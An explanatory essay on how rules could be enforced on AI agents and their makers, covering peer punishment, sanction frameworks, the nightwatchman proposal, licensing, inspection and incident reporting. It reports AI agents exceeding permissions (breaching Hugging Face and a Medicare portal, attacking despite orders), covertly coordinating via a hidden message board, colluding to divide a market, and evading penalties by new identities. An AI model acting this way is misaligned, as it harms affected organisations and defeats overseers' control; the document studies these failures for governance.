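Where no central authority enforces the rules, AI agents could make it easier to find out who has broken them. A standards body with no power to punish could publish its rulings in a form that software can read, and an agent could check them before every transaction. Medieval merchants had to rely on letters and gossip for this information. The agent's operator would still need a reason to turn down a good deal with a rule-breaker.

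### AI systems that denounce one another

The science fiction writer David Brin would have AI systems enforce rules against one another. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that only one thing has ever restrained powerful people, which is competition with other powerful people: lawyers against lawyers, companies against companies. Humans will soon be too slow to catch AI systems that cheat, so he wants other AI systems to do it. He proposes that:

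- each powerful AI system has a registered identity, anchored in a particular piece of hardware, which anyone dealing with the system can check;
- a higher-ranked system vouches for each weaker one;
- a system that exposes another's misconduct earns memory, processing power or other resources;
- people, companies and other AI systems refuse to do business with any system that will not prove its identity.

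By 2026 Brin was calling for a unique digital licence for every agent, according to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026).

The rewards sensibly compensate the system that does the work. But somebody has to own the memory, hand it out and decide which accusations are true. Otherwise a system could earn processing power by denouncing innocent rivals, and would also gain business from their disgrace. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin agrees with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees, so his scheme is less decentralised than it first appears.

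Brin also says that nobody needs to define misconduct in advance. This has an advantage, since no list could cover everything an AI system might do wrong. But Hadfield and Weingast's model suggests that leaving misconduct undefined would weaken the boycott. If some systems treat copying a website as theft and others treat it as research, they will boycott different offenders, and each boycott may be too small to work. A body that ruled on new conduct case by case, as courts do, would keep much of the flexibility and still tell everyone whom to boycott.

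### Rules with an "or else"

*Institutional AI*, the framework later tested in a simulated market, borrows from Ostrom's work on how to describe rules. In 1995 she and Sue Crawford distinguished three kinds of statement. A strategy describes what somebody does in given circumstances. A norm adds that they must, may or must not do it. A rule also specifies what happens if they don't comply, which she and Crawford called the "or else".

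"Firms on this exchange must not divide the market between them" is a norm, and adding "or else they lose a third of their profit" makes it a rule. *Institutional AI* argues that safety training gives AI agents only norms, which an agent may override when under pressure to reach a goal.

Their framework uses software to enforce rules with penalties. A public document called the manifest lists what is forbidden and the penalties. One program, the Oracle, checks the agents' actions and messages against the manifest, and another, the Controller, imposes the penalties. In one version, the penalties escalate as they did in the simulated market, and an agent can recover from each one, for example by earning credits for helpful behaviour after a fine.

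The mathematics is simple. If an agent's payoff from an action is *u*, the framework changes it to

u − S

where *S* is the sanction, which is zero for an agent that complies. If *S* is larger than the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule, no agent can profit by breaking it alone.

This assumes the Oracle catches every violation. If it misses some, *S* has to be larger, as in Becker's rule. The condition also covers only an agent that breaks the rule while everyone else complies. Two agents that break it together may gain more than either could separately, or may hide each other's violations. This gap is serious because collusion is one of the main problems the framework is meant to solve.

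The researchers also argue that their approach works better for large numbers of agents. Without it, checking whether 1,000 agents will behave well together would mean examining 499,500 pairs. Under the framework, somebody checks the rules once and then keeps track of 1,000 agents. This would be much less work, but somebody may have to check the penalties again when powerful new agents arrive, because what an agent can gain by breaking a rule often depends on which other agents are present.

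*Institutional AI* uses Ostrom's vocabulary, but its agents do not govern themselves as the villagers she studied did. The Controller imposes every penalty and the agents have no say in the rules, so the framework resembles a police force with unusually clear rules. This suits a marketplace with a single owner, who can make every agent accept the Controller as a condition of entry, but it does not help on the open internet, where nobody has that power.

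### Whether the peers have different interests

Törbel's farmers watched one another because a neighbour's extra cow ate grass that their own cows needed. An AI agent has a similar reason to object to another agent's misconduct only if that misconduct could harm it or its operator.

Törnberg warns that agents that look separate may share an underlying model. Brin's (2026) proposal depends on AI systems staying separate enough to compete sincerely, which he accepts may be hard for them.

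Sharing a model affects punishment differently from reporting, because one report can be enough, but cheating became unprofitable only when at least four traders punished the cheat. The table shows the chance that at least four of ten peers will punish.

| Chance that each peer punishes | If the ten decide independently | If all ten decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 20% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% |
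| 50% | 83% | 50% |
| 70% | 99% | 70% |

Copies that all decide alike do slightly better than independent peers when each peer is unlikely to punish, because they never end up with only two or three punishers. Independent peers do much better when each is fairly willing to punish. However, the table favours copies because it doesn't account for an offender that runs on the same model as its peers. In that case, whatever led it to offend may also lead them to excuse it or join in.

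Using different models with rival goals would help but would not be enough. The two firms in the simulated market competed for profit but still tended to divide the market between them, because the customers bore the cost. Peers generally punish offences against themselves rather than against outsiders. The villagers of Törbel had no particular reason to protect a village further down the valley. Members of a cartel may well punish a firm for cutting its prices, even though the public wants it to cut them.

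Decentralised enforcement will protect outsiders only if some of the punishers share their interests. In a market, these punishers could be agents that buy on behalf of customers. If an AI agent's misconduct harms the general public, it is much less obvious who would send an agent to represent them.

### Whether the peers can outmatch the offender

If an offender gains 10 and each punisher can take away 3, four punishers are enough to cancel the gain. If the offender gains 1,000, it takes 334. Each punisher still loses only 1, but the group has to organise far more of them.

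A strong offender can also retaliate, as some did in the simulated town. Suppose retaliation means that a trader who punishes a cheat loses 6 instead of 1. Each trader gains only 5 if the cheat is stopped, so even a trader whose help would decide the outcome is worse off for helping.

A boycott works only if the offender needs its peers more than they need it. Unlike a shop with many competitors, the only supplier of an essential service does not have to worry about losing customers. An AI system that thousands of businesses rely on could be in the same position.

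For this reason, Brin wants AI systems to be roughly equal in strength. A system that grows and behaves well would earn the right to reproduce, partly by splitting into smaller ones that can compete fairly. He expects some system to try to cheat, but suggests that AI systems may by then have found better ways to keep competition fair. This is the weakest part of his proposal, because a system that has outgrown the others has little reason to split, and if it refuses, the others may no longer be strong enough to make it.

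AI agents enforcing a rule can add to their numbers quickly, but so can the offender, because either side's operator can start a hundred more copies in far less time than a village needs to raise a hundred more farmers.

### Whether offenders face long-run consequences

Harré uses a prisoner's dilemma to show how penalties that grow with each offence can make co-operation worthwhile. Two players each choose whether to co-operate or defect, and their choices decide how many years each spends in jail. Each player's record, *k*, counts that player's defections, and a defection adds λ × k years to the sentence, where λ sets how harsh the system is. One player's sentence is then:

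| | The other player co-operates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player co-operates | 1 year | 3 years |
| Player defects | 0 + λk years | 2 + λk years |

Without the penalty, defecting saves a player one year whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect and serve two years each, although they would have served only one each if both had co-operated. With the penalty, defecting leaves a player worse off when λk is greater than 1.

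If λ is 0.4 and the count includes the current offence, the first defection adds 0.4 years and the second adds 0.8, so the defector still gains from each. The third adds 1.2 years, which is more than the defector gains. The system thus penalises a couple of mistakes lightly but deters repeated defection.

Everything depends on the record staying with the player. Over 100 rounds against a partner who always co-operates, the totals are:

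| What the player does | Years in jail |
|---|---|
| Always co-operates | 100 |
| Defects twice, then co-operates | 99.2 |
| Always defects under one name | 2,020 |
| Always defects, under a new name each round | 40 |

A player who can change names does better by always defecting than an honest player does by co-operating. An AI agent may be able to change names just by making a new copy of itself or opening a new account.

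In Harré's example, a central rule imposes the penalty. He contrasts this with tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by co-operating and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat needs no court and almost no memory, but a player who uses it has to accept being cheated before responding, as well as the losses from retaliating.

Tit-for-tat works only if the players are likely to meet again. Let *w* be the chance of another round after each one. Against a tit-for-tat player, someone who always co-operates gets one year in prison each round, for an expected total of 1/(1 − w). Someone who always defects gets no prison time in the first round and two years in each later one, for an expected total of 2w/(1 − w). Co-operating is better only if *w* is above one half. For an AI agent that runs for ten minutes and deals with each stranger once, *w* is well below that, so the agent has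 little reason to co-operate unless it cares what happens to its operator or to later copies.

Törnberg proposes holding operators accountable, since they last longer than their agents, and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. As an example, he has built MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents. Under his proposed publishing system, operators earn credits when their agents write adequate reviews and spend them when their agents submit papers. An operator whose agents never review anything eventually cannot publish, so the rule also helps with the problem of who pays.

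Agents could still collect credits by writing shallow reviews or praising one another's work, so Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews. He also points out that open records can help people hold agents accountable, but can help agents co-ordinate without permission too.

Unplanned practices like these are one reason Törnberg calls social theory "only a starting-point" for designing AI institutions. A good first test would be to have AI agents play the game from Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Researchers could vary whether the agents share a model and whether they keep their names between rounds, then see which agents pay to punish and whom they punish. Without such tests on the models in question, a designer who relies on peer punishment is assuming that AI agents will punish each other as people do, even though people do so partly out of anger.

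### A watchman in every colony

Long-run consequences also fail to deter rule-breaking if they arrive too late. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which people have settled other star systems and galaxies. If one colony conquered a neighbour, nearby galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave punishment to others.

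Bargains would be just as hard to enforce. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources as Andy wants, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to do the same for Earl. Tit-for-tat would be little use, because if Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he hears about it.

Forethought accepts that colonies could mostly govern themselves if defending a star system is easier than attacking one, but it worries about three exceptions. Colonies might waste enormous resources racing one another to claim new territory. One colony might discover a way to destroy the universe, if physics allows it. A cruel colony might create vast suffering that nobody outside could stop. Even if each colony is very unlikely to do any of these things, Forethought thinks that across billions of galaxies some would.

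It therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property. The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone in its colony, check how the colonists used computers and heavy industry, and stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. It would otherwise let the colonists live as they liked.

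Distance matters in this argument because it delays the response, so the argument also applies to a very fast offender. If an AI agent can do irreversible harm in a few minutes, peers who take an hour to notice cannot prevent it, no matter how many there are. The software that blocked every crime in the simulated town did a nightwatchman's job on a small scale, except that the researchers could switch it off.

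The strongest objection to the nightwatchman is that nobody could switch it off. If its rules were wrong, or if somebody had secretly changed them, the people under it could not resist, whereas Ostrom's villagers could change a bad rule at their next meeting. The surveillance needed to find hidden weapons could also be used to find political opponents. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the nightwatchman's rules, but if updating them is too easy, offenders may change them as well, and if it is too hard, a mistake could last indefinitely.

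Identical nightwatchmen might also share a fault. Suppose any design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 percent chance that all the nightwatchmen are flawed. With 100 unrelated designs, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one is flawed, but on average only 1 percent of colonies are affected. Variety is safer if the damage stays local, but riskier if one rogue colony could destroy everything.

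Forethought says that nobody should trust any present government with this kind of power, and that it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its short list of rules. No developer can offer such a guarantee today, since even an explicit order did not always stop Mythos 5 from attacking. The guarantee would also be needed before the first probe left, because afterwards nobody in the colony would be strong enough to correct a mistake.

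## Regulating the companies that build and run AI

An enforcer that cannot influence an AI agent may still be able to influence the company that built or deployed it. Governments have regulated companies since the first factory laws, and most of the conditions their methods rely on still hold when the product is AI.

### Why companies are easier to govern than AI agents

A company has assets and managers, and it usually keeps the same name, bank account and address from year to year, so a regulator that has fined it can find it again. It may also lose customers after a scandal. Because it expects to deal with the same regulator for years, it has a reason to behave well that an AI agent running for ten minutes lacks.

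There are also few leading developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would place its strictest duties on developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Only a handful of companies meet both thresholds, while Britain's first factory inspectors had to cover thousands of mills.

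Operators are much more varied. A bank that uses AI agents already has a regulator, but a hobbyist who runs an agent anonymously, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, calls for something more like policing.

The threat of a fine has a limited effect even on a large company, because shareholders pay it and the manager who took the risk may have left by then. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a developer with $100 billion in assets may take too little care over a risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. This is the main argument for stopping some products before they hurt anyone.

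### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has judged it safe enough. Drug approval is the example people most often propose for AI. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide because she found the safety data inadequate. The drug went on sale in many other countries and caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress strengthened the system by requiring companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe.

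An American drug company today goes through roughly these steps:

1. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people.
2. It gives the drug to a few people to look for harm, and then to larger groups, usually comparing them with patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment.
3. It sends the results to the FDA, including data on individual patients. The agency's own scientists reanalyse them, normally over about ten months.
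4. If the FDA approves the drug, the company keeps reporting side effects, and the agency can withdraw its approval.

A regulator needs staff who can redo the company's analysis, the courage to refuse a popular product, and an agreed measure of success. The measure is the hardest to supply for AI. A trial of a blood pressure drug can measure blood pressure, but no comparable number shows whether a general-purpose model is safe, because its users may give it tasks as different as writing a poem and running a company's computer network.

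Testing can miss rare harms from both drugs and AI. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of people tested.) A developer would need three million test runs without a disaster to show with the same confidence that an AI agent does something disastrous in fewer than one run in a million. The agent would also have to be unable to tell the tests from real work, a problem that doesn't arise with drugs.

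Time is another obstacle. A ten-month review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 starting in June 2026 would end in April 2027, but GPT-6.2 was out before the end of 2026. A shorter review could still look for specific dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon. This would resemble a customs search more than a drug trial, and it seems more realistic.

Licensing only the release of models would also miss some of the worst incidents so far. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. To cover such cases, a regulator would also have to license training or internal use, which means supervising a company's research before there is a product to examine.

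### Licensing without a law

The United States already has something close to licensing, although Congress has passed no law creating it. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for developers to show their most advanced models to the government before release. The order gave the government up to 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Lawfare reported a concern at the time that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime.

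The order states that it does not impose mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute authorizing it, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

In practice the administration found other ways to control releases. On 12 June it used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed two weeks after the ban that, under government pressure, it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term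 default.

By October Lawfare was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) uses the same term. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in August but has not published it.

The secrecy makes this a poor form of licensing even for people who want models approved in advance. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA expects and can appeal against a refusal. An AI company that doesn't know the standard can't design a model to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials refused a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed.

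The arrangement shows that a government can delay a model within days if it wants to, even when its legislature is slow. But companies may challenge such improvised powers in court.

### Inspectors inside the company

Inspectors examine how a company works, and can keep doing so for as long as it operates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, permanently stations at least two inspectors at each working nuclear power plant. They can walk into the control room, read maintenance records and watch how staff deal with a fault.

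An inspector at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 might have noticed what the company's own teams missed. Singh (2026) describes the events in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, drawing on OpenAI's technical report. Weeks before the Hugging Face breach, security staff found that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, and advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents' activity later disrupted the service, so OpenAI took it offline. The people who led the later security response did not know about the message board. They fixed the weakness they had found and let the tests resume, and the agents set up a new board.

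Each team had treated the agents' activity as a different kind of problem. Singh recommends that a safety team with the power to refuse a restart review everyone's findings together, and that the company record its reasons for any decision to resume. An outside inspector could then read those reasons. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) makes a similar point from auditing, where records made at the time of a decision are much better evidence than explanations written afterwards.

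METR's investigators did much of this work, but OpenAI had invited them and agreed the scope, which excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the changes it planned to make. The factory inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without the owner's consent. Inspectors of AI companies need the same right, and enough technical knowledge to understand what they find.

A regulator could put inspectors in every building of the leading AI developers, but would have more trouble finding enough of them to cover everyone who uses AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise some 60,000 more for money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). The authority is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" that would sift market data for possible abuse. A regulator of AI operators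 would have a similar number of firms to oversee and would probably need similar help, which would also produce false alarms.

### Starting gently and escalating

An inspector who finds a violation must decide how severely to respond. If regulators treat every mistake as a crime, honest companies become defensive and hand over as little as the law allows, but dishonest companies take advantage of regulators who rely on persuasion alone. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should begin with persuasion, become harsher if the company does not co-operate, and ease off again when it does.

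They drew this as a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, with advice or a warning. Above that come fines, then criminal penalties, then suspension of the company's licence, and at the tip, loss of the licence. The strategy is tit-for-tat, which works here because a company and its regulator deal with each other repeatedly. Companies listen to friendly advice partly because they know harsher penalties can follow.

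A regulator that could use only the harshest penalty, at the tip of the pyramid, would be weak in most cases. Nobody would believe a threat to ban a model with hundreds of millions of users over a late form, so the company could file its forms late without much risk. The regulator needs a credible response to offences of every size, and should take into account how the company behaved last time.

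The European Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic have so far followed a pyramid, though the Commission has not described them that way. They concern OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The Commission's AI Office has held enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

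| Response | What has happened, or could happen |
|---|---|
| Voluntary co-operation | Both companies handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient |
| Formal request for information | The Commission sent requests to both by October |
| Formal investigation | The Commission is preparing investigations that could open in December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Fine | Up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales |
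| Restriction | The Commission may limit a model's access to the EU market |

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report on the early steps. The Commission's requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the planned investigations. In early December a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

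The law may not cover these incidents at all, because the AI Act exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt it. If those experts are right, none of the threats below the second row of the table could be carried out in these cases, and the companies' lawyers presumably know that.

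Escalation also takes time. Five months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still reading replies. That is quick for European regulation and reasonable for correcting a company's habits, but much too slow for stopping an AI agent in the middle of an attack. A regulator that wants to use the pyramid for AI therefore needs an emergency exception that lets it start near the top and correct any mistakes later.

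### What a 3 percent fine would deter

Under Becker's rule, an offence is profitable if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's report of its securities filing, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The EU's largest fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, would be about $2 billion. If the Commission catches and fines one violation in four, the expected fine is about $0.5 billion, so a violation would be profitable if it gained the company roughly more than that.

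Half a billion dollars is less than three days' revenue for such a company. If skipping a safety check let it release a model a month early, and this raised that month's revenue by 10 percent, it would take in about $570 million more. Some of that would go on computing costs, so the violation might fall just short of breaking even. To deter a violation worth $1 billion in profit, the Commission would have to catch and fine about half of all such violations, even if it always imposed the maximum.

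The calculation leaves out other consequences companies care about. Customers may leave, other governments may investigate, and victims may sue. Losing access to the European market would cost far more than 3 percent of sales. But regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and a company may spend years appealing. The fine alone is probably too small to deter a company racing a rival to release a model.

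Fines can also discourage companies from reporting their own violations. If a company that stays silent has a one-in-four chance of a $2 billion fine, and one that confesses is certain to get the same fine, confessing costs an extra $1.5 billion on average. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, shows that the enforcer can fix this by setting the fine for confessing slightly below the expected fine for staying silent, which here means just under $0.5 billion. Companies then do better by reporting themselves, and breaking the law still costs them almost as much as before. The regulator also learns of the violation without searching for it.

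### Companies policing one another

An industry can write its own rules and check its own members instead of relying on a regulator. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant and grade it, and a bad grade can raise the plant's insurance costs. The companies, described in the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, had a strong reason to co-operate, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

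INPO also had the backing of a regulator. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's two top executives soon left.

The chemical industry started its own programme, Responsible Care, after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. For years the programme had no outside checks and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Membership may have given poor performers a respectable label while requiring little of them.

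A regulator that relies on self-regulation must still compare the industry's results with those of companies outside the scheme, and be ready to step in when the industry is too lenient with a member.

AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's motives, since a disaster at one developer could lead governments to shut down all of them. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas American nuclear operators in 1979 mostly had local monopolies. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay any model that failed a shared safety test, each would be promising not to compete for a while, and antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products.

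According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

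The claim may well fail, because saying similar things in public is weak evidence of an agreement, and American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule. But even a failed claim can have an effect, since a company's lawyers may advise it to stay out of any scheme that punishes a rival. That could leave only self-regulation without punishment, which failed in the chemical industry.

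The subscribers also have a point, because a safety pact could give real companies cover for behaviour like that in the simulated market described earlier, where two AI-run firms divided up the products and kept prices high. In a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems about right. Companies could safely share reports of dangerous behaviour and agree on how to test for it, while a public body with no product to sell would decide whether to delay or withdraw a model.

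### Private regulators with public licences

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a mixture of public and private control in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They doubt that governments can write detailed rules quickly enough, or hire enough people who understand AI. They would leave the details to private regulators that compete for business:

1. The government sets a result that companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
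2. Private organisations design ways to achieve it and apply for a licence to act as regulators.
3. Each AI company must hire one of the licensed regulators and follow its rules.
4. The government checks whether the regulators are achieving the result, and takes away the licences of those that are not.

Competition should reward private regulators that find cheaper ways to keep products safe. It could also reward the most lenient ones, since companies choose which regulator to hire. The government's main task is to prevent that by measuring results, so the scheme works best where results are easy to count. Self-driving cars crash often enough for a government to compare the safety records of different regulators' clients. Catastrophes caused by AI are hopefully too rare for that. If a private regulator's clients together have a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, there is about a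 90 percent chance that the regulator will still have a perfect record after ten years.

The FRONTIER Act would apply part of this idea to the largest developers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 with members of both parties. Its structure is a set of tiers, in which larger companies have all the duties of smaller ones and some more:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents |
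| Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework |
| Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough |

The verifier resembles Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, though it would recommend changes rather than write binding rules. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a prospective verifier would have to submit its methods to a new official in the Commerce Department to get a licence. The official would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored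 its advice. A verifier would report at least every six months, and would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The next section covers how to keep a verifier independent of the company that pays it.

The bill defines "safe enough" oddly. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh the expected damage from catastrophes. A model that brings benefits worth $100 billion a year and has a 5 percent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $50 billion a year. Few people would accept a 1-in-20 chance of such a disaster every year. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk well, so a verifier who wanted to approve a model could easily choose figures that let it pass.

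The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also become outdated. Developers keep learning to build equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The official could raise the threshold but not lower it.

The bill is stronger on emergencies, because the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer requested one. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. This would replace part of the present improvised licensing with a power that has written conditions and is eventually subject to review by a judge.

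Its ordinary fines are small for companies of this size. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so one that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million, less than a fifth of the EU's maximum for a company with $68 billion in revenue. Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately would be a crime.

The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, which would displace parts of laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but if the federal official were timid, no state could compensate with stricter rules. State attorneys general could still sue to enforce the federal rules.

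OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Support in Congress is less clear. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after it went to committee on 23 July. None of the eleven bills in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to the headline.

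Even if the bill passed quickly, it would take time to produce results. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due by the end of June. If the official licensed the first verifier then, the largest developers would have another year to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2028.

### Learning from accidents

Regulators approve new aircraft designs, as they do new drugs, but flying became so safe partly because investigators study each accident and the whole industry changes in response. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does the investigating. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. The board cannot punish anyone, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes people more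 willing to talk to investigators.

| | Drug approval | Air accident investigation | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Effects on patients in a planned trial | What happened on one flight | Scores on tests, with no agreed measure of overall safety |
| Who holds the data | The company, which must give them to the regulator | Investigators, who take charge of the flight recorders | The developer or operator, which mostly decides what to share |
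| How fast the product changes | The molecule stays the same for decades | A design flies for decades, with approved changes | Developers release new models every few months, and operators can change an agent's instructions at any time |

Accident investigation suits AI better than drug approval in one respect, because it does not require anyone to predict every danger or agree on a single measure of safety. It needs a good record and an investigator with the right to see it. AI agents already produce a record, but it is reliable only if they cannot alter it.

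Learning from accidents has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to be harmed, or nearly harmed, before it can begin, so it is no use against a disaster that happens only once. Second, a lesson from one accident helps only if the next model resembles the last. Unlike a design fault in a 747, the cause of an attack by GPT-5.6 may be gone from GPT-6.2, or may have taken another form. Lessons about the company's practices, such as who can stop a test, should stay useful for longer than lessons about the model.

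More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, are trying to build such a system for AI agents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes their draft, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report any case in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses and keep records of the agent's instructions, actions and permissions as evidence.

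The draft also sets deadlines. A member would tell the affected organisation as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days. An agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse a failure to report. This rule is sensible because Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that a real programmer was simulated.

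An Nvidia executive told Axios that the model for SAFE is NASA's aviation safety reporting system. Pilots have used that system since 1976 to report mistakes in confidence. NASA removes their names, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver is a large part of what pilots get in return for reporting, and SAFE doesn't offer one. Its members couldn't promise one, because only governments can waive a fine, and the draft admits governments only as observers.

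SAFE is also voluntary, so a careless company can decline to join, and a member that hides an incident would risk little beyond embarrassment. The chemical industry's experience suggests a voluntary scheme won't be enough. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have already proved insufficient, and wants mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate.

### Twelve weeks of silence

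On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model got into a restricted part of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the site, twelve weeks later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

The direct damage seems to have been small. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the model reached both public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen any patient's records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still called the incident unacceptable and complained to Sam Altman about the delay. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, adds that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

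Because of the delay, Services Australia went twelve weeks without a warning from OpenAI to close the gap that the model had used, and anyone else could have used it in that time. Many organisations delete their computer logs after a month or two, so a victim who hears late may have to rely on the intruder's account of what it did. Australians had to rely on OpenAI's own review for the assurance that the model had not reached patients' records.

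Hugging Face may have suffered the greatest harm. The breach came twenty days before OpenAI's agents opened the message board from which they attacked Hugging Face. A regulator that heard about the breach in June would have had nearly three weeks to ask how OpenAI kept its research models away from other people's computers. It might have asked the wrong questions or received a reassuring answer, but nobody outside the company had the chance to ask.

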